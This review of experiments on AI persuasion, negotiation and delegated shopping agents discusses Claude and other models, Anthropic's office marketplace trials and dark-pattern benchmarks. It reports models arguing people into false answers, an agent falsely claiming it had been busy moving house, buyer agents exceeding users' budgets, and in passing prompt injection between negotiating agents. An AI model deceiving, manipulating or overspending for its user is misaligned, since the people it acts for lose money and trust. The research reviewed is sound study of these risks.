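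People talking to the finance chatbots didn't seem suspicious. They gave the chatbot an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The health chatbots got 3.0 or less.

### Paid human persuaders

None of these experiments shows that AI persuades better than a person would. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, with 1,242 people recruited online. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Others earned money for persuading them to choose a particular answer, which was correct about half the time. Another group of quiz takers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, as the persuader, and a final group took the quiz alone.

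Quiz takers were more likely to choose the answer Claude argued for (67.5%) than the answer a human argued for (59.9%). The gap was wider for false answers, at 45.7% against 35.4%. People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a human did. It rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78% when a human did.

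This is good evidence that a chatbot can beat a motivated amateur, although the amateurs wrote about 14 words per question and Claude wrote 70. A professional timeshare salesman would be a harder opponent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews political experiments that suggest models roughly match expert consultants and debaters. The advantage also depends on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did no better overall than the human persuaders from the first study, although it was still better at arguing for false answers.

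Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead and lost about one point with each further question, which would leave it roughly 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead and lost nearly all of that. The decline came mainly when the models argued for wrong answers, and human persuaders showed no such decline. People may have caught the models lying and become more careful. They may also have learned to recognise the models' style, since Liu and colleagues found that the models repeated the same rhetorical patterns far more than people did.

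It is less clear why the models persuade people. Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally", which was associated with more compliance. The large political experiments suggest that models persuade by giving information. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of facts in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or any tailoring to the listener. They also report that Lin and colleagues found that models persuaded voters in three countries by presenting facts and evidence. The evidence on personal data is mixed, since Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to someone's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

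If chatbots persuade people mainly through factual claims, Lachman's fear of a chatbot that knows its target's vanities may be less urgent than the problem of checking what a chatbot says. Few buyers can check twenty claims about a gearbox during a chat. A buyer's agent could check some of them, whether or not the seller had studied the buyer.

### Bargaining in person against a model

Getting someone to accept a price is a different task from changing their opinion. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 students at the University of Osaka divide 100 points, worth ¥40 each, in each of ten rounds, one of which counted for payment. A third of the students bargained with each other, and the rest with GPT-5.4, which they knew was an AI. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counter-offer, and the first could refuse that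 and make a final offer. Each further offer multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

Two players who cared only about money could work out the deal backwards. In the last stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6² = 36 after two delays. To keep the game from reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the middle stage, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. So the first player could open by offering 16 points, and the second would have no reason to refuse.

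Almost nobody did this. Students' opening offers to a human averaged 41.7 points and those to the AI averaged 38.2, a difference worth ¥140. GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 openings. Students were no easier for the AI to exploit, since they accepted opening offers below half 86% of the time from the AI and 85% of the time from a human.

Fu and colleagues also ran a version in which the AI's earnings could go to another participant, and people accepted low offers more often, 98% of the time. Fu and colleagues attribute the increase to concern for the other person. But participants knew only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they may have had other reasons for accepting more often.

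GPT-5.4's instructions covered the rules of the game but didn't tell it to drive a hard bargain, as a shop's instructions would. *Brave new procurement deals* describes three experiments in which a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer and people played suppliers. The people were business students in two experiments and professional negotiators in the third. A competitive chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, and finished sooner. But suppliers trusted it less, were less satisfied and were less keen to deal with it again. Losing a supplier's goodwill hurts a firm that needs the same supplier next year, but a similar loss doesn't matter to someone selling one bicycle.

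A model's advantage may not come from conversation. Fu and colleagues cite supply-chain experiments by Chen and Huang in which AI suppliers mostly did about as well as human ones. The exception was when human retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, with no conversation. In that case, the AI suppliers got higher prices.

People also treat a counterparty differently if they believe it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round (£0.73 against £0.88). Others left them out of deals more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in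 the deals they did join.

Telling players that an AI was acting for a human made little difference to the gap. A buyer who sends a personal agent to deal with human sellers may therefore avoid their sales talk but get a worse price because she used an agent. However, the game involved small sums and no real AI, and an agent that bargained better than its user might make up the loss.

### Warnings, labels and experience

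The readers in the fourth row of the book table had all the ordinary protections, with a warning that the chatbot would promote certain titles and a "Sponsored" label beside each one. They chose sponsored books at a rate 5.7 percentage points lower than unwarned readers did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margins of error allow for a drop of about 12 points, but even then the rate would be far above chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the labels but didn't apply them to the chatbot's arguments. The labels also appeared only beside the sponsored books, while much of the persuasion was in what the model wrote about the others. Sometimes the chatbots even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

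Changing what the chatbot writes may protect people better. In tests without human participants, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that the best of four short user requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table gives each unsponsored option its own row, which makes these options harder to neglect. But users have to know to ask for a table, and a company that earns money from sponsorship could try to train the model to resist such requests.

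Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to do little against persuasion. The people in the shopping, book and investment experiments knew they were using a chatbot. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in Hebrew in which models were as persuasive as humans even when participants knew they were talking to a model. These results don't rule out a small benefit, because the main experiments didn't compare people who knew with people who didn't. Disclosure clearly matters in bargaining, where people can respond by offering less.

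Experience helps under one condition. Jones and colleagues asked 123 undergraduates questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then had five short conversations with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the student's group, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer.

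After a perfect record, the adviser changed the student's answer 95% of the time. After giving four wrong answers in a row, it still did so 61% of the time. The researchers had picked questions on which students were very unsure, so some would have switched anyway. They estimated that share as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence was about 0.21, which gives roughly 40%. Seeing the adviser fail four times therefore reduced its influence considerably but didn't remove it.

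Trust earned by good advice also carried over to bad advice. When an adviser with a perfect record argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, 96% of students accepted it. An agent could exploit this by serving its user well on small purchases and then steering them on a large one.

People stopped learning which advisers to follow when the researchers no longer revealed the correct answers. Across all the experiments, people who got the answers followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. Someone buying a bicycle mostly doesn't get the answers either. She may find out about the brakes within a month, but she will probably never learn that the seller would have taken $60.

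This is hard to reconcile with the fading that Liu and colleagues observed, because their quiz takers seem to have grown warier on their own. Compliance fell from 73% to 61% after people stayed confident in a correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Perhaps the quiz questions made false arguments easier to catch, or perhaps the people who stayed confident were warier to begin with. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment noticed that a bad adviser was often wrong but couldn't tell why, and they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely.

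### Longer dealings, larger sums and the chance to leave

All these experiments measured people within a single session. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a conversation with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so some effects do last. But those conversations moved people towards the truth, and later evidence would tend to support that change, whereas riding a bicycle could expose a false belief about it. The experiments also don't show whether people grow warier of a persuader or more attached to it over months. Compliance fell over ten questions in the quiz, while Sabour and colleagues found a weak tendency for people to make more harmful shifts in later emotional scenarios.

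The stakes were also small: a dollar, an e-book, at most ¥4,000. People probably check more carefully before buying a car, though a seller also has more reason to try to steer them. In the DeepMind experiments, the effect on people's opinions differed from the effect on how they staked money, so a 30-point effect on a rating may not carry over to a house purchase.

The experiments also kept people in the conversation. Sabour and colleagues required ten turns and Akbulut and colleagues five, but a real buyer can stop answering after the second message. The couple who bought the timeshare had agreed to spend hours with the salesman, and that agreement may have mattered more than anything he said. Most of the experiments also barred outside help. Salvi and colleagues asked readers not to look up the books, and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who used a search engine or an AI tool. A buyer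 at home can ask a friend, search for the price of new gears, or paste the seller's message into her own AI assistant.

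## Experiments in which people let an agent bargain for them

A buyer can use an AI assistant as an adviser by pasting in a seller's message, or she can let it answer the seller, agree on a price and tell her afterwards. Zhu and colleagues gave people both options in the same bargaining game. People preferred the adviser, but their groups seemed to earn more when they could let the AI do all the bargaining.

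### Trading chips with help

The 243 participants, recruited online, traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the colours, so a chip could be worth more to one player than to another. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one at random. The game ended after nine turns, and each player's score was the value that trading had added to their chips. Participants received $10 for just under an hour, plus a bonus that averaged $4.50.

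In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people played this game without AI, and their groups achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain. They played cautiously, making small trades and preferring to swap one chip for one chip, which looks fair but can rule out trades that benefit both players. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both Ana and Ben, and a red one is worth 20 cents to Ana and 40 to Ben. If Ana offers one red for one green, she would gain 30 cents but Ben would lose 10, so he would decline. If she offers two reds for one green, she would gain 10 cents and he would gain 30.

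An agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better, reaching about 60% when copies of it played one another in simulation. Zhu and colleagues then offered this agent to their human players in three forms, one in each of three games. The adviser suggested a move and gave its reasons, and the player could edit the suggestion or ignore it. The coach commented on a move after the player had drafted it. The delegate made the move, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't stop the move. On every turn, players could use the help or play alone. Nobody could see whether the others were using it, and the instructions didn't mention that the agent was good at the game.

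Afterwards, 44% of the players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, while 19% preferred the delegate, 15% the coach, and 21% no help. One player who liked the adviser wrote, "I still have full control."

Groups with access to the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more of the possible gain than the earlier groups without AI. The difference was 2.6 points with the coach and 0.6 with the adviser, both too small to distinguish from chance. The delegate's advantage is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the delegate made no difference). But after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help, the p-value rose to 0.10. They also report that individual players gained 2.8 points with the delegate, but this is the group's gain divided by three, so it isn't further evidence.

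The people who preferred the adviser may not have been making a mistake. Judging by the size of the bonuses, 2.8 points is worth about 65 cents a game, and a player might reasonably give that up to keep the final decision.

### The human filter

The delegate did better than the adviser and the coach, although all three ran on the same agent. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to what they call the human filter, meaning that people shrink, edit or ignore good suggestions before these reach the other players. A delegate gives users no chance to do this. When players asked the adviser for a proposal, they sent it unchanged 71% of the time. When they edited it, they made the trade smaller in about half the cases and bigger in 37%. The coach had less influence. Only 30% of its users changed an offer after reading its comments, and when they were deciding whether to accept someone else's offer,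 they kept their first answer 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

People plausibly ignore some of the advice they ask for, but this doesn't explain most of the gap between the adviser and the delegate.

| Help on offer | Accepted trades that the AI helped propose | Joint gain per trade | Accepted trades that people proposed alone | Joint gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
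| Adviser | 158 | 3.20 | 157 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 157 | 2.90 | 200 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 160 | 3.29 | 186 | 3.11 |

The AI's proposals led to about as many trades in the adviser games as in the delegate games, and they were nearly as good even after people had edited them. Trades that people proposed without any help account for 158 of the 179 extra units of gain in the delegate games (nearly nine tenths), calculated as the number of trades times the gain per trade. Groups with the delegate also reached about 62% of the possible gain, slightly more than all-AI groups, although people made more than half of the proposals themselves. That difference is within the margin of error, but the result would be odd if the AI's proposals were the reason for the improvement.

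Zhu and colleagues recognise that the unaided trades account for the result. They suggest that the delegate acts as a "market-maker", whose bolder proposals improve the offers that everyone else makes. But the adviser games had just as many good trades from the AI, and people's own offers there stayed poor. Alternatively, the better players may have chosen to make their own proposals in the delegate games because they couldn't overrule the assistant. That would make the unaided trades look good even if the AI hadn't improved anything.

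The same doubt applies to the experiment's most encouraging result. In delegate games, players who never let the AI propose anything for them earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier groups without AI, and slightly more than players who used the delegate. If the effect is real, agents can help people who don't have one, and a player would do best by letting others delegate. But the gain falls just short of significance (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and Zhu and colleagues concede that it is at least partly due to who chose to play alone. Some of these players may also have used the AI to answer offers. In a real market, agents would also affect people without them through prices, which a game with chips can't show.

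The players also believed they were dealing with people. In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players labelled on screen as AI got worse terms, so the delegate might have earned less if everyone had known about it. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility, and also point out that a one-for-one swap can show that you are trustworthy, which helps among people who will deal again. That is a reason to keep the human filter when negotiating with a regular supplier, though it matters less when buying one bicycle from a stranger.

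One proposed compromise is a delegate with a "veto window", which shows its user each move and then makes it unless she objects in time. This would probably appeal to the people who wanted control, but a user who feels she has to check every move doesn't save much work.

The game suited the AI because the experimenters assigned each player's preferences as numbers, which the agent could not misunderstand. Each player saw only the quantities on offer and a stated reason for the trade, so there was no long exchange of messages in which to frighten or charm anyone. Any advantage therefore came from proposing better trades, and the experiment doesn't show how well an agent protects its user from a manipulator.

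### Who writes the instructions

Players in the chip game could accept or decline the agent's help but could not influence how it bargained. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for agents, which then negotiated with one another in an experimental marketplace.

Qian and colleagues report that results varied more between agents than they do when people negotiate with one another, which suggests that differences between users affected the deals through their instructions. Agents might have been expected to reduce these differences, since someone too embarrassed to make a low offer in person can tell an agent to make one. Anthropic describes the same experiment as finding that people's demographic characteristics and how they wrote instructions affected how well their agents did.

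Human differences survived delegation in that market, and may even have grown. One possible reason is that people don't stick to their own plans well. Someone who plans to bargain hard often softens when the seller is friendly, while an agent with the same plan can follow it to the end. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), which proposes using agents to test theories of negotiation, treats this steadiness as an advantage. Negotiation scholars have long recommended being both warm and assertive, but people tend to act as if they had to choose. Researchers can set an agent's warmth and dominance separately, vary each in small steps, and keep them fixed over many negotiations. For an ordinary user, the same steadiness means that a bad instruction will do harm in every deal.

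Skill at writing instructions for an agent may also have little to do with skill at haggling. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition between negotiating agents and scored them for warmth and dominance. They compared the scores with the agents' language, including how often an agent hedged, asked a direct question, expressed gratitude or said "we". But they found theories of human negotiation didn't fully explain what happened in the negotiations. For example, an agent can use prompt injection against its counterparty, or reason through its position in writing before it replies (chain-of-thought reasoning). People who often use chatbots may be more likely to think of these techniques than experienced hagglers.

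### Project Deal

Anthropic spared the 69 employees in its office market most of this work by basing their agents' instructions on the interviews with Claude. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents traded on the company's messaging software, where they got turns at random and could use each one to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. In the run that counted, they listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

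Everyone's agent in that run, and in one of the three unofficial runs, used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know how the runs differed, or which one was real, until they had completed a survey about all four. The comparison between the models therefore rests on simulated sales, and nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

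| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The price effects come from comparing the same items across runs, using the 161 items that sold more than once. The effects were a couple of dollars per item, against a median price of $12 and an average of about $20. Relative to the average price, users with Opus got about 13% more when selling and paid about 12% less when buying. The two effects add up when a strong agent meets a weak one, so the same item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus.

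Some items sold for much less when Haiku was the seller's agent. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing bidders pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. A broken folding bike, apparently the one Rowan's agent bought for $65, went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling.

Anthropic notes a reason to discount the price effects a little. It could compare prices only for completed deals, so if Opus was better at picking promising opportunities, some of its advantage came from that and not from haggling. Anthropic also reports that items cost $24.18 on average when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when both were Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect it found for buyers when it compared like with like, so much of it probably reflects which items those pairs happened to trade.

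The missing deals may have hurt Haiku's users more than the bad prices did. In the real run, the average employee took part in five or six deals, counting both purchases and sales, so two fewer is a big drop. A bad price moves money from one colleague to another, but a missed deal can leave both without any gain, unless somebody else's agent makes a deal with one of them instead.

### Whether people notice a weaker agent

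The employees rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair and either end meant unfair to one side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage, and worries that the losers in a real market might not notice either.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who paid too much for a lamp and charged too little for a guitar would have rated the two deals toward opposite ends, and the ratings would have cancelled out in the average.

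A better test is a survey question that asked employees to rank the runs by everything they had bought and sold in each one. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Seventeen ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher, a split that chance could easily produce. But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to rank the Opus run higher for the result to be significant, so the survey could have come out this way even if many of them had noticed a difference.

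The employees saw the results of all four runs before they ranked them, and 11 still preferred what the weaker agent had done. This doesn't quite fit the explanation in Baronchelli (2026), *Who governs the swarm?*, that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That explanation does hold for ordinary trade, where someone who sells her bike for $38 never finds out that a better agent would have got $65.

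Those 11 may well have been right. The agents bought different things in different runs, and getting something you want matters more than saving $2.45. Someone whose Haiku agent overpaid for a novel she loves has done better than the colleague whose Opus agent bought him a second copy of his own snowboard. If that is the explanation, people overlooked the loss because it mattered less than what their agents happened to find. A loss of the same 12 or 13% on a car would be harder to ignore.

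### What difference did the users' instructions make?

Some employees wanted a gentle negotiator. Mark said he would be trading with coworkers and didn't want to seem like a haggler. But Brian told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first."

Anthropic found no significant benefit from instructions to bargain aggressively, like Brian's. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for this, the difference was about $1 and no longer significant. Aggressive buyers, if anything, paid 56 cents more than others. The agents followed their instructions, as the cowboy example shows, but their manner had little effect on the price.

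Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this and the results of Imas, Lee and Misra. One difference is that the employees talked to Claude instead of writing the instructions themselves, which may have turned a wide range of personalities into fairly similar negotiators. Claude also decided from the transcripts who counted as aggressive. People may also differ in ways that matter more than tone. The sellers who asked for more did sell for more, and an agent can use the prices a user gives it even if it doesn't reproduce the user's toughness.

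The agents also made some choices that would have been hard to predict from the interviews. Mikaela had allowed her agent to buy itself one present for under $5, and it spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, another agent apologised for its slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm, but an agent that falsely told a buyer that a bicycle had new brakes would be deceiving them in its user's name.

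Most participants still said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for an agent like this.

### Knowing the user and bargaining for her

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September with a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books, each looking for one its user would enjoy over the summer. Participants also ranked ten books, which made it possible to check how accurately each agent represented its user's taste.

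Anthropic checked whether each agent preferred the same book as its user in each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten books. The agents matched their users on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An agent choosing between two of these books would therefore go against its user's taste about two times in five. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be right. Some of the mistakes matter little, because people don't care much which of two similar thrillers they get. Others are more serious, such as giving a guide to keto baking to someone who loves Russian novels.

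Bargaining skill can't correct this kind of mistake. Suppose a buyer would value a touring bicycle at $150 and a folding one at $100, and the seller of each would accept $60. She mentions in her interview that her flat is small, so her agent buys the folding bicycle, for $65. She gains $35, but she would have gained $90 if the agent had bought the touring bicycle for $60. Of the $55 difference, $5 is due to poor bargaining, since the agent could have bought the folding bicycle for $60. The other $50 is due to the agent not knowing what she wanted, and she would have lost it however well the agent bargained.

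Project Swap found a similar imbalance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about the participants.

In the chip game, the agent couldn't misread its user, so any losses came from bargaining. The price comparison in Project Deal also concerns only bargaining, because it compares what a given item sold for. Both results leave out misread preferences, which seem to have been the larger problem once agents had to deal with people's actual tastes.

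Human review looks more useful when the agent doesn't know everything the person wants. A player who edits the adviser's proposal in the chip game is interfering with a calculation based on exact numbers, but a reader who rejects her agent's proposed book swap because she can't stand the author is adding information the agent lacked. How much users should let an agent do therefore depends on which kind of mistake the agent is likely to make. A delegate makes sense for a standard item at a stated price limit, such as a particular phone in a particular colour. An adviser is probably worth the extra effort for a book, or for a bicycle that someone will ride for ten years.

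Another remedy is to give the agent more information about the user, through a longer interview or access to old purchases and messages. This also gives the agent's maker the intimate knowledge that worried Kapoor and colleagues, so the agent's loyalty to the user matters more as it gets better at matching the user's taste.

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Such experiments are easier to repeat with agents than with people, who would remember having haggled over the same book. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected the outcomes more than the instructions did. But if most of the shortfall came from missing information, a stronger model would mainly reduce the smaller part of the loss, unless it also learned more from the same five-minute conversation.

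### Colleagues, small sums and one model on both sides

Project Deal had no group of employees who did their own haggling, so it shows that Opus did better than Haiku, but not that either did better than people would have done themselves. Rowan might have got the bike for $50 by putting a note on the office noticeboard. He might also never have written the note, in which case even a mediocre deal made by an agent would have been an improvement. The chip game does have a comparison with unaided people, but they played in an earlier study. Zhu and colleagues checked that the recruitment, pay and rules matched, but they still advise caution in comparing the two groups.

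The participants in Project Deal were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and were presumably keener on the idea than most people. They were also colleagues, so a seller who hid a cracked frame would have to explain it to the buyer later. This makes honest listings more likely than among strangers, and probably makes fairness ratings higher too.

Participants could part with the money easily because Anthropic had given them $100 each. They might have thought much more about their interviews, and complained more about the results, if the agents had been spending their wages. Similarly, the owners of the books in Project Swap already wanted to give them away.

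Both sides of every deal in Project Deal also used models from one developer. When Mikaela's agent asked for the ping-pong balls, the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Copies of the same model may agree more easily with each other than with an agent that a rival company has trained to get the best price for a shop. The chip game also used a single model, made by Google, where four of the study's five authors work.

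Anthropic says that it didn't make its marketplace especially competitive or adversarial. The employees' agents faced lowball offers, but none of the sellers was trying to cheat them. Anthropic says companies could compete for agents' attention as they now compete for people's. It also warns that trading through agents might bring prompt injection and attempts to get agents to reveal secrets, attacks that researchers study in simulated markets.

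## Simulated markets that test how well agents protect their users

Tests that use deceptive web pages, which look the same to every visitor, are the closest researchers have come to trying the same tricks on people and on their agents. Most other tests are simulated markets in which agents deal only with other agents. These markets can show which agents are easier to exploit, but not whether their users would have done better by dealing directly.

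### The same pages for people and agents

Dark patterns are parts of a web page that steer visitors into something they didn't want. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 700 web tasks around them, 600 on generated sites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. A typical task is to buy a bouquet for under $30 from a shop that has preselected premium shipping. Six agents and 200 people attempted the tasks. The people had the same instructions as the agents and no warning about dark patterns.

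The people fell for the trick in 31% of their attempts on the generated sites and 33% on the real ones. The agents' rates ranged from 60% to 79% on the generated sites and from 55% to 71% on the real ones. The agents could use the sites, since every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks on the generated ones when Cuvin and colleagues removed the tricks.

| Trick (generated sites) | People who fell for it | Agents that fell for it, best to worst |
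|---|---|---|
| Adding costs or items quietly | 55% | 50–86% |
| False urgency | 23% | 50–88% |
| Misleading wording or layout | 23% | 47–66% |
| Claims about popularity | 18% | 60–94% |
| Obstacles in the way of the cheaper or more private choice | 44% | 86–100% |
| Unwanted steps that seem compulsory | 34% | 46–72% |

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) had a less discouraging result. The researchers inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer sites as visitors used them, and compared five agents with 29 people. Agents and people had similar weaknesses. Both avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing buttons and fake popularity claims more than 85% of the time. The tricks were realistic enough that 25 of the 29 people thought they came from the sites themselves. The participants were mostly young, well-educated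 people who shopped online every week, so they may have been harder to fool than most.

Both studies tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the models don't explain the difference. The software around the models may explain some of it. Three of the agents in SusBench ran on Browser Use, as did the most resistant agent in DECEPTICON.

The tasks probably matter too. Guo and colleagues made their instructions specific enough that an agent wouldn't need to ask questions, for example by naming a jacket, its colour and its size. One of the DECEPTICON tasks is to buy "the best Air Fryer", so any claim on the page about air fryers can influence the choice. If this is the reason, precise instructions protect the user from a shop's claims about its products but do much less against a preselected box.

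The air fryer task also shows how longer reasoning can make an agent easier to manipulate. With a small allowance for reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed an urgent pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With a large allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later took it as a hint that the promoted air fryer might be good and bought that one. Across all the generated tasks, the larger allowance raised the share of tricks that worked from 38% to 71%. The share also rose with model size, from 39% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL to 74% for the largest.

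Cuvin and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable seems too strong, because the smallest Qwen model avoided many of the traps by failing to make progress on its tasks. It completed only 12% of them and fell for the trick in 39%, so at least 49% of its attempts ended with neither outcome.

Warnings helped the agents somewhat. Four of them completed an average of 23% of the tasks without help, 43% when their instructions described dark patterns, and 58% when a second model pointed out the tricks on each page. People completed 81% without help.

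*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tests slightly newer models, without a human comparison. With the more protective of two sets of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 90% of the tasks in which the price changed on the way to checkout and 27% of those in which the shop added an extra item to the cart. GPT-5.1 also repeatedly missed the price changes. A spending limit protects the user only if the agent checks it against the price on the payment page.

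### A $500 budget and a $900 phone

To study bargaining, researchers give one model a buyer's instructions and another a seller's, let them exchange messages, and use the final price to calculate how well each did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of real electronics, vehicles and property this way. Both agents were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer was told to get the lowest price it could and to refuse anything above its budget.

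Nine models each played both roles, against one another and against themselves. With 50 products and five budgets, this gave 9 × 9 × 50 × 5 = 20,250 negotiations of at most 30 rounds each. The main score was the discount, calculated as (retail price − final price) / retail price.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes one of the failures. A buyer authorised her agent to spend up to $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. The agent did quite well by the main score because it got a 10% discount, but it exceeded her limit by $400.

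Zhu and colleagues set some budgets below the seller's cost to test whether buyer agents would walk away, which is usually the right choice in such a case. Across all budgets, the small model Qwen2.5-7B overspent in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, o3 in 2.7% and GPT-4o mini in 0.4%. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell on the users with the least to spend.

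Zhu and colleagues also found that buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest, partly because a deal that fits a low budget must include a large discount. But some agents paid more than the retail price, often after telling a seller their budget when asked.

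Zhu and colleagues measured how much a weaker agent costs its user by having it negotiate against a strong one, DeepSeek-R1. Buyers using GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers using DeepSeek-R1, far less than the roughly 12% Anthropic found for buyers in its office market. Sellers using the weaker models lost more, with prices 7% to 14% lower when DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer.

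The 14% is a fall in price. Stanford HAI calls it a loss of profit, but the loss of profit would be larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and its price drops 14%, from $100 to $86, profit falls 70%, from $20 to $6. The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mainly reflect sales of expensive property and are weak evidence about phones.

All nine models are now out of date, so the overspending rates may not apply to current models. The comparison between unequal agents should stay relevant for longer, because some people will always have a weaker model than the shop does.

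### The advantage of answering first

In a two-agent negotiation, the buyer has already found a seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also simulated the search. In the larger of its markets, agents for 100 customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent could search the listings, send messages and pay, and the businesses' agents could reply and propose orders.

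The researchers scored each purchase as U = V × F − P. V is the value to the customer of having her whole request met, which they set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price she paid. If the dish costs $11 on average, V is $22. An agent that buys it for $10 at a restaurant that meets every requirement gains its customer $12. An agent that pays $9 at a restaurant without the live music she requested loses her $9, because F is 0. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' scores.

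GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when they were given the three best-matching businesses. When the commercial models had to write their own searches, they still did better than someone who chose the cheapest matching menu without checking for the seating or the music.

When the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. This weakens one of the main attractions of an agent, that it can look at far more sellers than a person would.

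Bansal and colleagues think the decline is related to agents' habit of accepting the first proposal they receive. In a separate test, agents did this between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third proposal. The researchers estimated the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times (60% against 13%) in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor.

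An agent that takes the first acceptable offer loses nothing if the later offers are the same. It does worse when the first business to reply isn't the best one, which is more likely when the list of businesses is longer. Taking the first offer also changes what businesses compete on, since a restaurant would gain more from replying a second sooner than from cooking better or charging less.

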